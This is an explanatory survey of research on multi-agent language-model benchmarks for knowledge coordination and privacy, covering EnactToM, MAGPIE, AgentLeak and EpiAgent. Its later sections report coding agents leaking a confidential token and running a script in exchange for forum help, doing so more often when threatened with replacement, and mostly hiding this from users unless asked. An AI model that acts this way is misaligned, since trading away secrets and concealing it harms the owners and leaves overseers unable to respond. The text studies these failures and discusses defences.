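EnactToM, published in May 2026, is a set of 300 tasks in simulated 3D houses. Most involve three agents. Each agent has private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In 57% of the tasks, agents can message only certain partners. Half of the tasks are purely cooperative, and in the other half agents also have private objectives. The goals combine physical facts, such as a bowl being on a table, with formulas about knowledge. The formulas have depth 1 in 112 tasks, depth 2 in 79 and depth 3 in 109.

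In one task, a picture frame has to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows which cabinet but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is in a closet but can't enter the closet. Agent 2 knows neither fact. Agent 0 only had to tell a partner the cabinet's number, but it spent the first 15 turns on other things. Meanwhile, agent 1 guessed a cabinet and sent agent 2 to put the frame there. By the time agent 0 wrote to agent 2, the frame was on the wrong cabinet and the trial was almost over.

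Agents could also fail such a task because they can't find or carry things. To check for this, Juneja and colleagues ran a control in which every agent was told all the secrets, and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this filter, 51% of the generated tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information. In the actual test, agents got twice as many turns and messages as in the control, to allow for the extra work of coordinating.

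The secrets could contain facts but not advice about whom to tell. When the researchers relaxed their check for such advice, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%, because the agents followed the advice instead of working out what their partners needed.

An AI coding agent wrote the tasks, using existing tasks as examples. Current models had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard set and 90% of those used for the hard set. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each model's agents solved the task and the percentage in which they correctly answered the questions about each other's knowledge.

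| Model | Standard: solved | Standard: answered | Hard: solved | Hard: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

The asterisks mark models for which some attempts are missing. Juneja and colleagues counted these as failures, so the true scores may be higher.

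Each model tried each task three times. On the hard set, no model solved any task all three times, although the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. All these scores date from May 2026. By November, OpenAI's models had reached GPT-6.1, so the scores don't show what the newest agents can do.

### What the zero means

The headline comparison, 0% for actions against 45% for answers, holds actions to a stricter standard. On the hard set, actions average 5% and answers 45% when each is scored on a single attempt. When all three attempts must be right, the averages are 0% and 16%. The gap is large either way, but the 0% adds little information beyond the 5%, because an agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would succeed three times in a row only about once in 8,000 sets of three.

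The sample also seems to be smaller than the 150 tasks in each set, because the published percentages and error margins fit 40 tasks per set, with three attempts at each. If so, Gemini-Pro's 6.7% on the hard set means it succeeded eight times, each on a different task.

On the standard set, there is no general gap between acting and answering. The four models with complete results solved 28% of the tasks on average and answered 27% of the questions correctly, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. The gap therefore appears only on the set that the researchers steered most strongly towards tasks where agents had failed to act. That can explain why success fell, but not why correct answers became more common. The questions on the hard set may be easier. An agent can guess whether a partner thinks the fridge is open or closed, but it will rarely put a picture frame on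 the right cabinet by guessing.

The transcripts are better evidence that agents fail to use what they know. Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 (93%) to breakdowns in coordinating knowledge. In seven, an agent held back a fact that a partner needed until it was too late, as with the picture frame. In eight, an agent did its physical job but never made sure that the right partner knew. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. For example, only one agent knew which table a glass belonged on, and it could write only to agent 1. It tried to write to agent 0, but the system refused the message and named agent 1 as the only possible recipient. The agent then wrote to agent 1 about a chest of drawers instead of the glass.

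Other failures involved private objectives. In one task, the shared goal was to have a fridge open, but agent 1's private goal was to have it closed. Agent 1 announced that it would close the fridge and then did. Juneja and colleagues treat this as a failure to foresee how teammates would respond. But agent 1 may have understood its teammates and preferred its own objective, so some of the 93% may reflect what agents wanted rather than what they failed to track.

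A more basic limit for nested knowledge goals is that EnactToM scores success on physical facts alone. It uses the knowledge formulas only for the questions at the end. In another task, agent 0 had to know that the fridge was open, but agent 1 opened it on turn 3 and never mentioned it. An epistemic planner would count that goal as unmet, but the task score does not include it. A team could therefore get full marks without achieving any of the knowledge goals if it met the physical ones.

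Success was low at every depth of nesting, so deeper nesting was not the main source of difficulty either. Agents failed even when they only had to notice that a partner lacked a fact, which requires depth 2.

### How EnactToM turns knowledge into ordinary facts

To check that each task has a solution, Juneja and colleagues compile its goal into an ordinary planning problem, much as Muise and colleagues do, but they create variables only for knowledge that the goal mentions. Suppose the goal is for a bowl to be on a table and for agent 0 to know that agent 1 knows this. Agent 1 is in the room with the bowl and can send agent 0 two messages.

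1. The compiler creates a variable for "agent 0 knows that the bowl is on the table", another for "agent 1 knows it", and a third for "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows it".
2. It adds an "observe" action, which makes agent 1's variable true if the bowl is on the table.
3. It adds "inform" actions, with which agent 1 passes on the fact. Each uses up one of two tokens that stand for its messages.
4. It adds further "inform" actions, with which agent 1 tells agent 0 that it knows the fact. These also cost a token each.
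5. It replaces the knowledge formula in the goal with the variables for "agent 1 knows it" and "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows it".

An ordinary planner called Fast Downward can then find a plan. In this plan, agent 1 puts the bowl on the table, observes it there, and tells agent 0 that the bowl is there and that it knows this.

The last message is unnecessary if agents report only what they know. Agent 0 can then conclude from the first message that the bowl is on the table and that agent 1 knows it, just as Bob learned the color of Ann's card from what she must have known in order to speak. Counting both messages is a safe mistake, since it can only make the planner reject a task that the agents could have solved.

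The compiler is less strict about outdated knowledge. The actions above add knowledge but never remove it, so if someone moved the bowl after agent 1's message, agent 0 would still count as knowing that agent 1 knows where it is. In this task, the goal also requires the bowl to be on the table at the end, which rules out the most obvious errors.

A plan found in this way shows only that an outsider who knows every secret could direct the agents to success. The control run has the same limit, because its agents also know everything. Neither check shows that agents who know only their own secrets could find the plan, which Engesser and colleagues require of an implicitly coordinated plan. Even a perfect reasoner may therefore need a lucky guess to solve some of the hard tasks.

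In one of the published examples, four agents stand in a line. Each can write only to its neighbours and can send only one message. Only agent 1 can see a box on a cabinet. The goal is for agent 0 to know that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows that agent 3 knows the box is there. This goal has depth 4, which exceeds the benchmark's own limit. In Juneja and colleagues' solution, agent 1 tells agent 2, who tells agent 3, and agent 0 infers that all this has happened.

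Under Chandy and Misra's rule, however, confirmation that agent 3 knows must travel back through agents 2 and 1 to agent 0, and agent 2 has already used its only message. The agents act in turns, which could serve as a clock, but this helps only if agent 0 is certain that the others passed the message on, and without an agreed plan it would be guessing. If each agent could send two messages, they could achieve the goal in five: from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 and 1 to 0.

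### Leaks between agents that work together

The knowledge goals in these examples all require someone to know something. When researchers test whether agents can keep someone from knowing something, they usually call this privacy.

*MAGPIE* (October 2025) contains 200 tasks in which several agents have to reach an agreement and nobody is trying to steal information. The private information matters to the outcome, so an agent can't protect it by ignoring it. For example, a buyer might have to negotiate a price without revealing the most they could pay. Even when explicitly told not to disclose the sensitive information, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. The agents also often failed to reach an agreement or complete the task, so leaking information did not reliably lead to success.

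Whether sharing information counts as a leak depends on who the goal says must not learn it. Suppose an agent at a clinic asks another to book an appointment and includes the patient's diagnosis, which the second agent does not need. If the final confirmation mentions only the time, anyone who checks just that message will find nothing wrong, although the second agent now knows the diagnosis. *AgentLeak* (February 2026) examines such cases in 1,000 scenarios with five language models, covering final outputs, messages between agents, and shared memory. It finds that checking only the outputs misses most of the privacy violations. A designer who writes ¬K_i s for each outsider i therefore has to decide which of the system's own agents count as outsiders.

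In *Got a Secret?* (May 2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa simulated a social network on which thousands of agents interacted for a simulated month. The agents violated privacy more often in social exchanges over several turns than when they answered a single message. *Loose Lips* (October 2026) studies how two agents that remember facts about their users draw these facts out of each other in a dialogue.

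Such a rise can happen even if agents do not give in to social pressure, because a secret only has to be revealed once to become known. If each message had an independent 2% chance of revealing the secret, the chance after 20 messages would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. To show the effect of pressure, a test has to compare conversations of the same length.

A secret can also leak without any single agent revealing all of it. If Bob tells Anne the first two digits of a four-digit code and Carol tells her the last two, Anne knows the code. To prevent this, Bob must consider what Anne may already have learned from Carol, even if his own answer looks harmless. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (September 2025) tests this kind of leak by splitting sensitive facts among several agents.

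The paper tests two defences. In the first, each agent reasons about what the person asking could be trying to infer. This reduced leaks but made the agents noticeably worse at answering legitimate questions. In the second, the agents consult each other before responding, which better balanced protecting secrets with being useful. This makes sense, since Bob alone can only guess what Carol has told Anne. But consulting also adds messages between agents, which is where *AgentLeak* found the violations that output checks miss.

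### Trading a secret for help

Agents may sometimes leak secrets for reasons other than losing track of who knows what. In November 2026, the AI Alignment Foundation and AE Studio, a technology company, reported an experiment in which coding agents had to repair a broken pricing service while keeping an access token secret. The researchers had told the agents that the token was confidential. The agents could use a forum with 24 other bots. The forum contained a solution, but to get it an agent first had to post the token and run an installation script.

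Agents posted the token in 15% of 181 such trials, compared with one of 43 trials (2%) with an ordinary forum. Artur Zaionts (2026), in *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов*, an article for the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal, adds that agents ran the script in 24% of the trials with conditional help. Of the agents told that this was their last attempt and that another model would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those under no such threat. Udinmwen (2026), in *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, rounds this up to a doubling.

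GPT-6.1-Sol never leaked the token in 50 trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leakage. With only 50 trials, GPT-6.1-Sol's true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%, which matters if a company runs thousands of agents.

These agents leaked the token much more often when they were offered something in return on the forum. If they had lost track of who could read the forum, they should have leaked about as often when there was nothing to gain. The request on the forum also asked for the token openly, so an agent could hardly post it without understanding that the others would then have it. Most of these leaks therefore look like trades, in which the agent gave up its goal of keeping the token secret for its goal of repairing the service. An epistemic planner with both goals would never do this, because it rejects every plan that ends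 with an outsider knowing the token.

This reading is uncertain because an agent may have treated the request as a routine login and not considered who else was reading. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask agents, before they post, who will know the token afterwards. Agents that answer correctly and still post the token are knowingly giving up its secrecy to fulfil the request.

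According to Zaionts, agents ran the script in 117 cases and afterwards told their users about it unprompted in only 15. When asked directly, they admitted it in 109. Only eight of the 43 agents that had given up the token said so unprompted, and the rest confirmed it when asked. The totals of 117 script runs and 43 leaks are too high for the 181 trials, where rates of 24% and 15% would give about 43 script runs and 27 leaks. The totals presumably include other trials or are wrong in Zaionts's article.

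If the proportions are right, most agents that could answer a question about what they had done did not tell the person who needed to know. In EnactToM, agent 1 also opened the fridge and told no one. In the first case, though, the silence may have been deliberate, because an agent has a motive to hide that it broke a rule. It would help to know whether the same agents also fail to report harmless facts that their users need.

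The silence matters because the owner will replace a leaked token only after learning that someone else has it. The system therefore needs a second goal: if an outsider knows the token, the owner must know that the outsider knows it. This goal has depth 2, and the system can still achieve it after the first goal has failed.

AE Studio's researchers recommend keeping keys outside the environment where agents work. An agent can't trade a key it doesn't have, regardless of its motives or how well it keeps track of its audience. This doesn't work for *MAGPIE*'s tasks, because the agent needs the private information to negotiate.

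### Joining language models to epistemic logic

EnactToM already combines the two approaches, but only to write the tasks. A language model proposes a goal in formal notation, and the compiler and planner check whether the goal can be achieved. The agents that attempt the task can't use the planner. In its present form it would be of limited use, because it needs a complete initial state and each agent lacks the others' secrets. An agent would have to plan over all the worlds it considers possible, as Bob does before he has seen the slip.

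Another approach is to give the agent an explicit record of its beliefs and train it to use this record. *EpiAgent* (October 2026) splits each decision into two stages. The agent first updates its beliefs about the others' private information, then chooses an action based on those beliefs. The agents learn by playing against each other, and the training alternates between the two stages. The first stage has its own reward, based on feedback from the game.

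The order matters in Kuhn Poker, one of the test games, because an agent that skips the first stage has no good way to decide whether to match a bet. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose Anne has the queen and Bob bets another chip. Before the bet, he was equally likely to have the jack or the king. If he always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack one time in three, the probability that he has the king is now (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. Matching the bet would win Anne two chips a quarter of the time and lose her two otherwise, for an average loss of one. Giving up also loses her one, so the choices are equally good. If Bob bluffs more often than this, she should match his bet.

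In both Kuhn Poker and a bargaining game, *EpiAgent*'s method beat agents that relied on prompting alone and agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its agents' beliefs also became more accurate with training and helped them choose better actions. But a belief about which card Bob holds has only depth 1, so success at Kuhn Poker does not show that an agent can achieve a goal about what Bob knows of Anne's knowledge. A learned record of beliefs also lacks the product update's guarantee that every conclusion follows from the description of the action.

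Thielscher and Son mention a closer combination, in which dynamic epistemic reasoning helps a language model plan its conversations around what the user believes. They list it among the logic's emerging applications and cite 2024 work by Davila and others.

A planner could protect a secret by checking each message before an agent sends it. The planner would compute the product update and block the message if an outsider would then know the secret. This would stop an agent from trading the token, because the planner would control whether the message is sent. However, the planner needs an event model that states who will read the message and what they already know. If a language model writes that event model, the check is only as reliable as the language model's account of the message's readers.
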